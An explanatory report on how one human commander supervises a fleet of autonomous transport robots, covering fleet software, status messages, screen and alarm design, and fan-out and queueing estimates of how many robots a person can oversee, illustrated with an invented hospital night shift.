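# How a human commander oversees autonomous transport robots by screen and voice

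## The commander, the fleet software and the robots

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a wheeled machine that carries goods through a building and finds its own way around people and objects. Most sites run a fleet of them. Software called the fleet manager assigns jobs and routes and collects the robots' status. A person on shift, the commander, watches the whole operation and steps in when a robot gets stuck. The commander has authority over every robot but does not normally drive them.

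Such fleets mostly work in factories and warehouses. Amazon has its own robot, Proteus, and *Mass AMR deployment at Toyota's Japanese plants* (Henry-Fellows, June 2026) reports a large rollout in car making. On 17 November 2026 the Swiss company BlueBotics announced software that sends jobs to robots and human forklift drivers from one system (MHW Magazine, *BlueBotics brings forklifts and warehouse robots under one control system*). Hospitals use AMRs to carry specimens, medication, linen, meals and sterile instruments (Siwek and Świetlicka, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, 2026). It is less clear whether the robots relieve hospital staff. A seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, cited in the same paper, found that a delivery robot with a messaging app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were.

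"Commander" is a military word that some researchers have borrowed to study one person directing many robots. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (National Research Council, 2005), the summary of a 2004 workshop, instead uses "operators", who act by turns as monitors, controllers and supervisors. Industry usually says "operator" or "dispatcher", but a "dispatcher" can also be a program, as it is in Siwek and Świetlicka's work.

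### What the robot does alone, and what the fleet manager does

A robot driving down a corridor constantly works out its own position, typically by matching laser scans against a stored map. This is called localisation, and everything else the robot does depends on it. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), from the German car industry's association, VDA, lists standard errors that a robot can report and grades only one, the loss of its position, as "fatal". The robot also steers around obstacles, within the space the site allows. If a nurse steps out of a doorway, the robot has to stop using its own sensors and brakes, because a message to a server and back could take too long. VDA's interface does not include safety requirements.

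The fleet manager works one level up. VDA's minimum list of its functions includes assigning orders, calculating routes for robots that follow fixed lines, controlling traffic, clearing deadlocks, sending robots to charge, and communicating with doors and lifts. *How autonomous robots are managed* (Tomatis, 2023) describes how the software usually chooses a robot. Tomatis runs BlueBotics, so this is a vendor's account, though nothing in it is contentious. The software first discards robots that cannot take the load or fit the aisles, then picks the most efficient of the rest, usually the closest one with enough charge. When two robots need the same crossing, the default is typically first come, first served, but the site can rank them by the priority of their jobs instead. When a robot needs a lift, the fleet manager calls the car, has the door opened, waits for the robot to drive in and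 then selects the floor.

The fleet manager releases a route in stretches, and the robot may drive only as far as the last released point. If the wireless link drops, the robot keeps its order and continues to that point. So a robot that has stopped reporting may still be moving, and the last position a remote observer received may be out of date.

Robots have been taking over more of the route planning from the central software. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 of the interface in April, with rules for robots that plan their own detailed routes. The central software marks out zones, such as restricted areas or one-way passages, and the robots plan within those limits and send back their intended paths.

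Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, separate navigation and fleet control from a further level, hospital workflow, which covers whether anyone is there to load the robot, whether anyone can receive the delivery, and who has to clean the machine afterwards. A robot that navigates perfectly can still fail to make a delivery if no one is there to load it. In their study of robots asking for help, Siwek and Świetlicka assume that a specimen trip takes about six minutes of staff time for loading, coordination, receiving and cleaning, not counting anyone's walk to the robot. They chose this figure for a simulation and did not measure it.

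Lifts are the other shared resource. A robot waiting for a lift can't start its next job, however fast it drives, and adding robots may only lengthen the queue. In one scenario of the dispatch-controller study, with people doing all the carrying, Siwek and Świetlicka raised the assumed lift capacity from two to four, and the share of late deliveries fell from 55 percent to 3 percent. Lift capacity was the bottleneck in that scenario, and a commander can do little about such a limit by reassigning robots.

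### Supervisory control

The commander's role is a form of supervisory control, a term that predates these robots and that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to define. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A supervisory controller directs automated subsystems in the same way.

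Supervisory control has a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop, meaning it senses the world, acts, senses the result and corrects. The looser sense also includes a computer that only translates the person's commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a readable display, without such feedback. A transport fleet meets the strict definition because each robot corrects its steering many times a second, whether or not anyone is watching.

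Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, draw supervisory control as two loops. The lower loop runs between the robot and the world, and the upper loop runs between the person and the robot, through a screen and a way to give input. Both loops can stay closed when there is only one robot. A person overseeing several closes the upper loop with each robot in turn, while the others run on their lower loops. The number of robots a person can handle this way, called "fan-out", depends on how well the robots perform while unattended.

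Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This addition suits robot fleets because finding out why a robot has stopped can be harder than knowing what to do about it. One reason, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, is that the person at the top of a layered system sees little of the activity on the other layers. This is efficient in normal operation but seriously handicaps the supervisor when something goes wrong.

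### In the loop and on the loop

People who sell or study such systems often say that they keep a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers two different arrangements. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, reserves "in the loop" for systems that need human input at every stage, and uses "on the loop" for a person who monitors and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two more sharply by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the system goes ahead by default and they can stop or change the result.

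A gate and a switch can look almost identical on a commander's screen. A gate shows "Reroute through the other lift?" and waits for a tap, while a switch shows "Rerouting in ten seconds" and offers a cancel button. If the commander is on the phone, a robot with a gate stands still until the call ends, but a robot with a switch sets off even if the new route is a bad one. A fleet full of gates therefore builds up a queue of waiting robots, while a fleet full of switches lets through any mistake that nobody catches in time. Which design is safer depends on whether a delay or a wrong move would do more harm.

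The same person can hold both roles at once. Baum and Laux's example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for either role, although a person might have set its sensitivity beforehand. Transport robots divide up in much the same way. Ordinary routing runs by default. But VDA's interface also allows for an action that fails and then waits, marked "retriable", until a command arrives to retry it or give up. A robot that loses its permission to leave its planned path to get round an obstacle may, depending on how the site has set it up, stop where it is and wait for someone to intervene. If the site leaves these decisions to people, it has built gates into a system that otherwise runs on switches. (It could also let the software send the retry, and then there is no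 gate.)

So most fleets labelled "human-in-the-loop" probably mix the two, though this is an inference from how they work, not a count of installations. The label is little help in telling them apart. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "human-in-the-loop" among its keywords for a system in which a large language model, an AI model trained on text, assigns jobs to simulated robots. The model plans in every cycle whether or not the operator has entered a correction, so by Baum and Laux's test the operator is on the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more broadly that placing a person in, on or next to a loop tells the reader very little about who controls what. That seems right, and it is more useful to ask who controls each decision. In a hospital, for example, a delivery can't go ahead until the porter puts the specimen in the drawer, and the commander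 may have no part in it.

### A night shift with twelve robots

From here on, this report uses an invented hospital as its example. At night it has 12 transport robots, one commander, four porters and two lifts. The porters load and unload robots, free the ones that get stuck, and carry by hand whatever the robots cannot. The commander sits in a control room with a screen and a microphone.

The commander has four tasks: watch the fleet, diagnose what has gone wrong, change the plan, and send people. The first two come from Sheridan's list. The other two split what Sheridan calls intervening, because a commander in a control room has to send someone to move a bed or unload a drawer. The fleet manager now does much of the planning that Sheridan gives to the supervisor, and learning mostly happens after the shift.

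For long stretches the commander only watches. In the simulation of robot support, Siwek and Świetlicka assume that one mission in fifty meets a fault and that recovery takes twelve minutes on average. If the 12 robots made 200 trips in a night, there would be about four faults and 48 minutes of recovery work over the whole shift. Stepping in more often would not necessarily help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention (2026)* cites search-and-rescue trials in which operators usefully redirected robots over difficult ground, but also intervened when it was unnecessary or made things worse. Hospital corridors differ from rubble, but commanders there are presumably just as tempted to intervene unnecessarily.

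In this example of a delivery going wrong, Robot 7 leaves the basement pharmacy with antibiotics for a ward on the fourth floor. It rides up in the first lift, turns into the corridor and meets an empty bed parked across it. The robot brakes and looks for a way past within the space the site allows it to use, but finds none.

The lower loop has no options left, so the upper loop takes over. Robot 7 reports to the fleet manager that it cannot reach the next point on its route, and identifies that point. VDA's name for this error is "node unreachable". The robot can attach a description and a hint, but its sensors have detected an obstacle without identifying it as a bed. The fleet manager passes the alert to the screen, where the commander sees a stopped robot, a location and an error. These don't show whether the cause is a bed, a locked fire door or a cleaner's trolley that will be gone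 in a minute. The commander phones the ward, and a nurse looks down the corridor and says a bed is in the way.

Robot 7 could go back down and come up in the second lift, which opens on the far side of the ward, or a porter could move the bed. The detour uses lift time that other robots need, and the porter may be doing something more urgent. Suppose all four porters are busy and the commander chooses the detour.

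The fleet manager has to cancel the order, because VDA's rules don't let it alter a stretch of route that it has already released. Robot 7 then drops its remaining steps, reports them as failed and becomes idle. Only an idle robot accepts a new order. The antibiotics are still in the drawer, so the new order has to start within reach of where the robot is standing and send it to the same ward by the other lift. Once the robot accepts it, the error disappears from its reports and both loops are running again.

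The commander would have had to take this step even if a porter had gone to move the bed, because moving it does not clear the alarm. Robot 7 keeps reporting "node unreachable" until it accepts a new order. If the porter also steers the robot past the obstacle by hand, the operating mode determines what happens to its existing order. In the mode that VDA calls "intervened", the robot keeps the order and can resume it when it returns to automatic driving. In "manual" mode, the robot deletes the order at once, so it is free to move but has no destination.

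## What the monitoring screen shows and hides

Everything the commander's screen showed about Robot 7 behind the bed came from messages the robot had sent over the wireless network. At any moment, some readings on such a screen are a second old and others half a minute old, and they look the same unless the designers have taken care to distinguish them.

### From the robot to the screen

VDA's interface puts nearly everything into one "state" message. It contains the robot's position, heading, speed, battery charge, order number, remaining route, any load it can detect and any active errors. The robot sends this message on certain events, such as when it starts or stops driving, passes a point on its route or receives an order, or when an error appears or clears. Even without such an event, it must send one at least every 30 seconds.

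Neither a change of position nor a falling battery counts as such an event. The fleet manager therefore receives a new error almost at once, but between two route points a robot's position can be up to 30 seconds old. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 30 metres in that time. The robot can also broadcast its position, speed and planned path on a separate, optional channel, at a rate the installer sets. On a screen that uses both channels, a robot may move smoothly across the map while its battery reading is half a minute old.

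Robots send state messages on a "best effort" basis, so a lost message is not sent again. Each message has a timestamp and a counter that goes up by one, so a jump from 411 to 413 shows that message 412 is missing. A lost message usually does little harm, because every state message lists all active errors, not just the new ones. If the message with Robot 7's error had been lost, the next one would have included the error within 30 seconds.

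Silence is harder to interpret, since a healthy robot that is standing still may send nothing for 29 seconds. VDA reports real disconnections with a second kind of message, a "connection broken" notice that the robot leaves with the broker when it first connects. The broker is the server that passes messages between the robots and the fleet manager. Robot and broker then exchange a regular heartbeat, and if it stops, the broker publishes the notice. The timestamp on the notice dates from when the robot connected, so a screen that displayed it as the time of the loss could be wrong by hours.

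Some products mark a robot offline solely because its updates have stopped. The fleet page described in *Robot Monitoring*, documentation from the small vendor RoverNexus, does so after a few seconds. This works because those robots send updates continuously. Under the 30-second rule, the same cut-off would label parked robots offline for much of the night. The page's "Last Seen" column shows the time since the last update, which helps the commander judge how far to rely on the rest of the row.

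A fresh message can also mislead. The order number stays in the message after the robot finishes the order, until a new one arrives, so a box labelled "current job" may show a completed one. A robot that can't sense its load omits the load field, so if the screen shows the missing field as "empty", the robot could still be carrying a drawer full of antibiotics. The message also includes a yes-or-no value for whether the robot knows its position. If the value is "no", the coordinates are unusable, but poorly written software can still draw the robot there.

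The state message has no field for a camera image, so a site that wants video needs another connection. In September 2026 InOrbit.AI released free fleet software that combines a live map with camera views, according to AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement. In the field, video and other data can reach the operator at very different times. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of air and ground robots that find and assess casualties. The robots store their findings and send them only when the radio link is strong, which makes delivery reliable but sometimes late. Video from each ground robot goes to a separate web page with little delay. An operator could therefore watch live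 video from a robot whose latest casualty report has not arrived.

### Map, list, queue and alerts

OMRON's *Fleet Operations Workspace Core User's Manual* (2022) describes a typical set of views in software that coordinates up to 100 robots. A floor map shows where each robot is and which way it faces. A list groups the robots by type, and a jobs tab shows every job and its status. A dashboard counts how many robots are busy, available, unavailable or in need of assistance, and how many have their emergency stop pressed. A battery icon turns yellow as the charge runs low and then flashes red.

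The map also shows walls in black and whatever the robot's laser is detecting in blue. A bed across a corridor would appear as blue marks where the map has no wall. But the laser scans only a thin horizontal slice, about 20 centimetres above the floor on OMRON's smaller models, so a table shows up as four legs. A bed would presumably look much the same, so the commander could tell that something was in the way but would have to guess what.

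OMRON's restricted account for operators shows the robots and jobs but not the map window, presumably because users also edit the map there. An operator using this account can find out that a robot needs assistance, but can't see at a glance which other robots are heading for the same corridor.

A larger choice is whether to show everything or only the exceptions. *Attune* (2026), on the attention of remote robot operators, describes some operators who watch camera feeds continuously and others who respond when an alert comes up. A commander could plausibly follow a whole fleet of 12 robots on one map, but with 100, the count of robots needing assistance is probably more useful than 100 moving arrows.

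If a screen shows only exceptions, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as one. Waiting for a lift is not among VDA's standard errors, so a robot carrying a specimen could stand at a lift door for twenty minutes and never appear on a screen that lists only errors. To catch this, the hospital would have to add its own rule, such as an alert for any loaded robot that has not moved for five minutes.

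### Three levels of situation awareness

In 1995, Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For a commander overseeing Robot 7, the first level is noticing that the robot has stopped on the fourth floor. The second is understanding that a bed is blocking it and that a ward is waiting for the antibiotics. The third is foreseeing that the dose will be late and that a detour will take up the second lift.

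Different parts of the screen support each level. Map markers, battery icons and status colours help with perception. For understanding, the commander needs to see the error, the load, the job and the age of the data together, preferably in one place. For anticipation, the commander needs planned paths, arrival times and the job queue. VDA's robots can supply some of this information. Those that plan their own routes send estimated arrival times for nearby points, and the battery data can include the robot's remaining range. By default, the status line under OMRON's map shows only a robot's position, heading and speed, which all support perception, but users can add other details.

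### A robot marked "waiting"

Later that night, the screen lists Robot 4 as "waiting" on the second floor. The commander should leave it alone if it is queuing for a lift, send a porter or change the route if it is standing behind another bed, and find out where it is if it is out of contact. The messages contain enough information to tell these cases apart, though not always immediately.

| | Waiting for a lift | Behind a bed | Out of contact |
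|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Online | Online | Broken |
| Driving | No | No | Last known value, possibly "yes" |
| Errors | None | None at first, then "node unreachable" | Last known list |
| Further clue | Open request to enter a zone, or a lift call in the fleet manager's log | Perhaps an obstacle inside the robot's protective field | No new messages |

If the hospital has marked the area around the lift as a zone that robots need permission to enter, Robot 4's message will include an open request. If not, the reason for the wait may exist only in the fleet manager, which called the lift. A user's forum post, *Why is the task of crossing floors and reaching the end point*, contains a log from real fleet software with separate entries for taking the lift to the second level and for reserving a space that robots share. The reservation is marked "underway". The software had estimated 48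 seconds for the trip, but the finish time in the log is more than four minutes after the start. A screen that showed only "waiting" would leave out the explanation.

The bed is hardest to recognise in the first moments, because Robot 4 reports "node unreachable" only once it has determined that it cannot get through, and VDA sets no deadline for that. Until then, the screen shows a stationary robot without an error, just as it would for one waiting for a lift. But a robot standing in the middle of a corridor, with no open request and no job there, has probably met an obstacle. Somebody may also have pressed its pause button, but the state message has a separate field for that.

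If Robot 4 is out of contact, "waiting" may be false, since a disconnected robot keeps driving to its last released point. The fleet manager has that point on record, so the screen could show where the robot should be by shading the route from its last reported position to that point. Lifts make this harder, because a metal lift car can block the wireless signal and a robot that changes floors moves from one floor's map to another's. If the connection drops in between, the marker stays at the lift door on the old floor.

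VDA uses "waiting" as the status of any action that the robot has received but not yet reached. A robot driving at full speed towards a ward therefore reports the unloading there as "waiting". Software that copied this word into the robot's row would show a moving robot as stationary. It would be better to display "waiting for Lift 1, 2 minutes", "stopped, cause unknown, 40 seconds" or "no contact for 50 seconds".

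### Tests of other displays

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the user wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature city on a virtual table, with small drones flying around the buildings. A flat map, a text board with each drone's status, and a camera view float beside the city.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used it to supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. Each pilot did three seven-minute runs, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. Three times in each run, the experimenter froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions at all three of Endsley's levels. For instance, the pilots had to say how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop in the next minute. Other questions covered the progress of the inspection.

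| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection progress: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Inspection progress: understanding | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Inspection progress: anticipation | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drone status: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: understanding | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drone status: anticipation | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

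The large change was in the pilots' awareness of the drones themselves, which fell from an average of 0.86 across the three levels with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, and hardly changed further with 15. The small changes mean little because there were only six pilots and they differed widely. On a ten-point scale, the pilots rated their own workload at 4.2 with the smallest fleet and 6.3 with the largest.

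Pilots were asked which buildings had drones at work, and their score on this question was the only one that improved with every increase in fleet size. The improvement may have had nothing to do with the display, although Xu and colleagues credit the live 3D scan on the table, which showed where drones were working. With 15 drones spread over five buildings, a pilot who answered "all of them" would usually be right or nearly right. The score is the number of buildings named correctly divided by the number that were named, had drones, or both, so a pilot who named all five when four had drones would score 0.8 even without looking at the display.

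Productivity, measured as inspection points covered per drone, fell from 39.6 to 38.2 and then to 32.1, which Xu and colleagues connect with the loss of awareness. But there were only 532 points, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each. Part of the drop probably came from the drones running out of buildings to inspect.

With 5 drones, the pilots adjusted routes to speed up the inspection. With 15, they mostly left the autopilot alone and reacted to problems, managing by exception without anyone telling them to. One described running through a mental checklist over and over. Most of the pilots considered 5 drones realistic for real flights, although some preferred 10.

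All six used the same display, so the study can't show that a virtual table is better than an ordinary screen. The study also had no wheeled robots, and a 3D view presumably helps less with machines that stay on the floor. In early versions, selecting a drone made the table zoom in, rotate and follow it. Pilots complained that they lost the wider picture, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. A hospital screen that fills up with Robot 7's camera view when the commander clicks on its alert would cause the same problem.

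In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored self-driving ground and air vehicles for hazards using a visual display, a haptic display that signals through touch, or both. On a questionnaire, they rated their own situation awareness higher with the haptic display, alone or combined with the visual one, than with the visual display alone, and their workload did not increase. This shows that they felt better informed, but not whether they would have answered more questions correctly during a freeze. Still, a vibrating alert seems worth trying for a commander who is often on the phone.

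### Ranking and grouping alerts

VDA sorts errors into four levels. A robot with a "warning", such as a dirty sensor, can carry on, and nobody needs to act immediately. With an "urgent" error, such as a low battery, it can carry on but needs attention now. A "critical" error stops the current order, though the robot can accept a new one. After a "fatal" error, the robot can neither continue its order nor accept a new one until a person intervenes.

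These levels are based only on what has happened to the robot, not on what it is carrying. A linen robot stuck behind a trolley is "critical", while a robot with a low battery and an urgent blood sample is only "urgent". A screen that sorted by error level alone would put the linen robot first. The fleet manager has the priority of each job, so it can combine that with the error level. Similarly, Xu and colleagues recommend putting a drone that has a low battery and has also lost its GPS signal at the top of the list, ahead of less pressing cases.

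Many errors should never reach the commander. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. Much of VDA's list of 22 standard errors does not meet that definition. Fourteen are warnings, all about an order or other message that the robot received but could not use. For example, if the commander cancels an order just after the robot has completed it, the robot reports "no order to cancel" and keeps reporting it until it accepts a new order. An engineer may want a record of this, but the commander does not need to see it.

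Process plants have worked out how many alarms one operator can handle. The usual reference is *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, now in its fourth edition. The Energy Institute (2011) summarised the guide's recommendations as an average of one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, and a peak of no more than ten in ten minutes. About 80 percent should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. Emerson, which makes control systems, sets a slightly looser target of one or two per ten minutes and advises action above three. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants take most of these figures from EEMUA's guide and two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and often add their own limits.

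Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. The Energy Institute put the average at 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation, with peaks of 220 and 350 in ten minutes, respectively. About 35 percent of alarms were high priority, too many for the priorities to be useful. The target is achievable, however. Montgomery (2005) reported on 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, about a third of which stayed below one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation.

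Applying these limits to a robot fleet is an assumption, since a stuck delivery robot differs from an overheating reactor. If they do apply, the example hospital is far below the average limit, with four faults in a night against 48 permitted alarms in an eight-hour shift. The peak rate is the greater danger. If a fire door closes across the basement corridor while eight robots are on their way through, each reports "node unreachable", and the fleet manager adds a late-delivery alert for each. The commander then gets 16 alerts within a few minutes. IChemE would class this as an alarm flood, which begins at more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five.

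Grouping would reduce the 16 alerts to one or two. Each "node unreachable" error includes the route point the robot cannot reach, and robots coming from the same side will often report the same point. The software can combine these errors into a single line, "basement corridor blocked, 8 robots affected", which the commander can open to see the individual robots. Two of the drone pilots also asked for drones to be grouped by the building they were inspecting.

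A low count does not guarantee a useful list, though. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns against judging an alarm system by numbers alone, and considers whether the high-priority alarms help operators understand the situation. The line about the corridor helps the commander understand the situation only if it also shows which of the eight robots is carrying something urgent. Otherwise the commander still has to open the group and check all eight.

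## How many robots one person can oversee

Alarm limits cap the number of alerts, but some alerts keep a commander busy longer than others. Robot 7's blocked corridor required a phone call, a decision and a new order, while a robot low on charge may need only a glance. Estimates of how many robots one person can handle therefore start from how long a robot runs before it needs someone and how long it then keeps that person busy.

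### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time as how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the robot back to that level. Together, these times determine the fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once.

Suppose that a robot in the example hospital runs for 18 minutes on average before it needs help, and that helping it takes the commander 2 minutes. While one robot runs alone, the commander has 18 minutes for the others, which is enough for nine of them. Adding the robot that is running alone makes ten:

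fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 18 / 2 + 1 = 10

Each robot needs the commander's attention for 2 minutes in every 20, or a tenth of the time, so ten robots take up all of it. With ten, the commander is always attending to one of them, and if that robot stands still in the meantime, as Robot 7 did, only nine are moving.

The formula holds only if all the robots are alike and no two ever need help at once. The commander must notice each problem immediately, deal with one robot at a time and never pause in between. Interaction time must stay at 2 minutes however large the fleet is, and there must be enough useful work for ten robots. Olsen and Goodrich call the lack of such work "task saturation", and one of their examples is a space so crowded that the robots get in each other's way. A hospital with two lifts might reach task saturation before its commander runs out of time.

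The result also depends heavily on the two inputs, and the 18 and 2 minutes are invented figures for a fleet that needs a lot of help. The night shift described earlier had about four faults among 12 robots, or one for every 24 hours of robot running time. Even if each fault occupied the commander for the full twelve minutes of recovery, fan-out would be about 120. To estimate how many robots its commander can handle, a hospital should first find out how often they get stuck.

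### Measuring neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness, such as its speed towards its destination, against the time since anyone last attended to it. Effectiveness falls over time, and neglect time is how long it takes to reach the minimum acceptable level. On a single trip the drop is sudden, because a delivery robot drives normally until it meets an obstacle such as a bed, then stops. The average over many trips falls gradually because the obstacles are at different distances.

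In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random destination and timing it until it stopped making progress. The times were consistently too long because, as videotapes showed, users redirected a robot heading for a dead end before it got stuck, and gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to "activity time", which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

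Activity time is easier to record, and a hospital could probably extract it from the fleet manager's log of orders and errors. However, it depends on the commander as much as on the robot. A nervous commander who redirects every robot after five minutes will produce short activity times even when the robots work well.

Interaction time is harder to measure because the commander spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part of the total when there are several robots, which limits the benefit of a faster way to give orders. If entering an order took most of the 2 minutes, a faster method could save a lot of time, but if it takes only 10 seconds, halving that raises the hospital's fan-out from 10 to about 10.4.

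Most of the 2 minutes would still go on finding out what had happened and deciding what to do.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Real robots also wait, either because the commander is busy with another one or because nobody has noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

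fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In a test with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each person oversaw four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. Including the measured waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could oversee by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

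Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Some drones circled uselessly because their operator had forgotten them. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not reliable. A hospital robot that reports "node unreachable" would probably get attention sooner than a forgotten drone. A robot that stands at a lift door without reporting an error is more like the forgotten drones.

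Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared such formulas with people's performance. Twelve participants sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects, in eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight robots. They lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. The last two rows below show the results of applying the two formulas to the measured times.

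| | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction time (seconds) | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Neglect time (seconds) | 22.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 52.2 |
| Waiting time (seconds) | 8.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 67.6 |
| Fan-out without waiting | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Fan-out with waiting | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The teams did best with four to six robots. With eight, they collected no more objects than with six, and each robot spent half its time waiting. Neither formula reliably predicted this. The plain formula gave a different answer for each team size because the measured neglect time, which is how long a robot works without attention, more than doubled as teams grew, even though the robots were the same. With two robots, people often returned to one before it had reached its goal, which ended its neglect time early.

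The corrected formula gave steadier estimates, but they were far too low. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, yet these teams did best with more than twice that many robots. One likely reason is that the formula counts some time twice. While a robot queues, the commander is helping other robots, which is the work that fan-out is meant to count. Adding the delay from unnoticed problems is easier to justify, since no robot may be getting help then. The formula's limit and the best team size also measure different things, because a team can keep raising its score while some of its robots stand idle.

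### A queue with one commander

A queueing calculation accounts for waiting more directly. A factory can use the same calculation for one mechanic looking after several machines. As before, the robots run alone for 18 minutes on average and need 2 minutes of help, but both times now vary at random. They follow an exponential distribution, so a running robot is just as likely to need help in the next minute whether it has been running for one minute or forty. The commander helps robots in the order they stop.

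For a fleet of N robots, let p(n) be the share of time during which exactly n of them are stopped, including the one the commander is helping. Then

p(n) = p(0) × N × (N − 1) × … × (N − n + 1) × (2/18)ⁿ

and the shares for all values of n from 0 to N add up to 1. This fixes p(0), the share of time in which the commander has nothing to do. The average wait before help begins, in minutes, is

wait = 2N / (1 − p(0)) − 20

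With 8 robots, the probability that none of them needs the commander, p(0), is 0.289, and a robot that needs help waits about 2.5 minutes on average before the commander attends to it. With 12 robots, p(0) falls to 0.083 and the average wait rises to about 6.2 minutes.

| | 8 robots | 10 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander busy | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| Average wait for help | 2.5 min | 4.0 min | 6.2 min |
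| Robots that get help at once | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Robots that wait over 10 minutes | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| Robots running, on average | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

The fan-out formula leaves out the waiting time shown in the middle column. If ten robots needed help exactly one after another, the commander would always be busy and no robot would wait. When they need help at random times, each robot waits four minutes, even though the commander is free for 17 percent of the shift. The commander is free only when no robot needs help, so that time can't shorten the waits.

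Going from 8 robots to 12 adds fewer than two running robots, because the rest of the added capacity is lost to waiting for help. Waits also vary widely. In the fleet of 12, about one call in eight is answered immediately, while more than one in five waits over ten minutes. Those 12 robots call for help about 27 times an hour, so roughly six calls an hour involve a wait that long, compared with about one an hour in the fleet of 8. A ten-minute wait matters little for a cart of linen but a lot for an urgent blood sample. Helping robots with urgent loads first would shorten their waits but lengthen the others'.

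The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the commander notices every stop immediately and never slows down. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the commander reaches the limit at 8 robots, two fewer than the fan-out formula allows.

A simulation in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, also supports leaving the operator spare capacity. The simulated team performed best when required work took only half of the operator's time, because the operator could use the rest to attend to robots early. The figure of one half depends on the assumption that a robot gets steadily worse while it is neglected. A delivery robot that works normally until it stops benefits less from early attention. Free time helps the hospital's commander mainly by keeping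 the queue short when several robots stop at about the same time.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In November 2021, single commanders directed far larger fleets in the final field exercise of OFFSET, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. OFFSET was a programme on swarms of ground robots and small drones run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of two trained commanders, measured over twelve shifts. The shifts ranged from a couple of dozen vehicles to well over 100, counting both real and simulated ones. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles in a single shift.

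Grouped orders made this possible. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, the commander could point to a building and order a "Surveil" tactic. Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. Before a shift, the team also prepared mission plans that combined many tactics. The plan that opened the shift on 16 November contained eight tactics for a fleet of 91 real vehicles. The commander's effort depended mainly on the number of orders. If one order takes two minutes and covers ten vehicles, the commander spends an average of 12 seconds on each vehicle.

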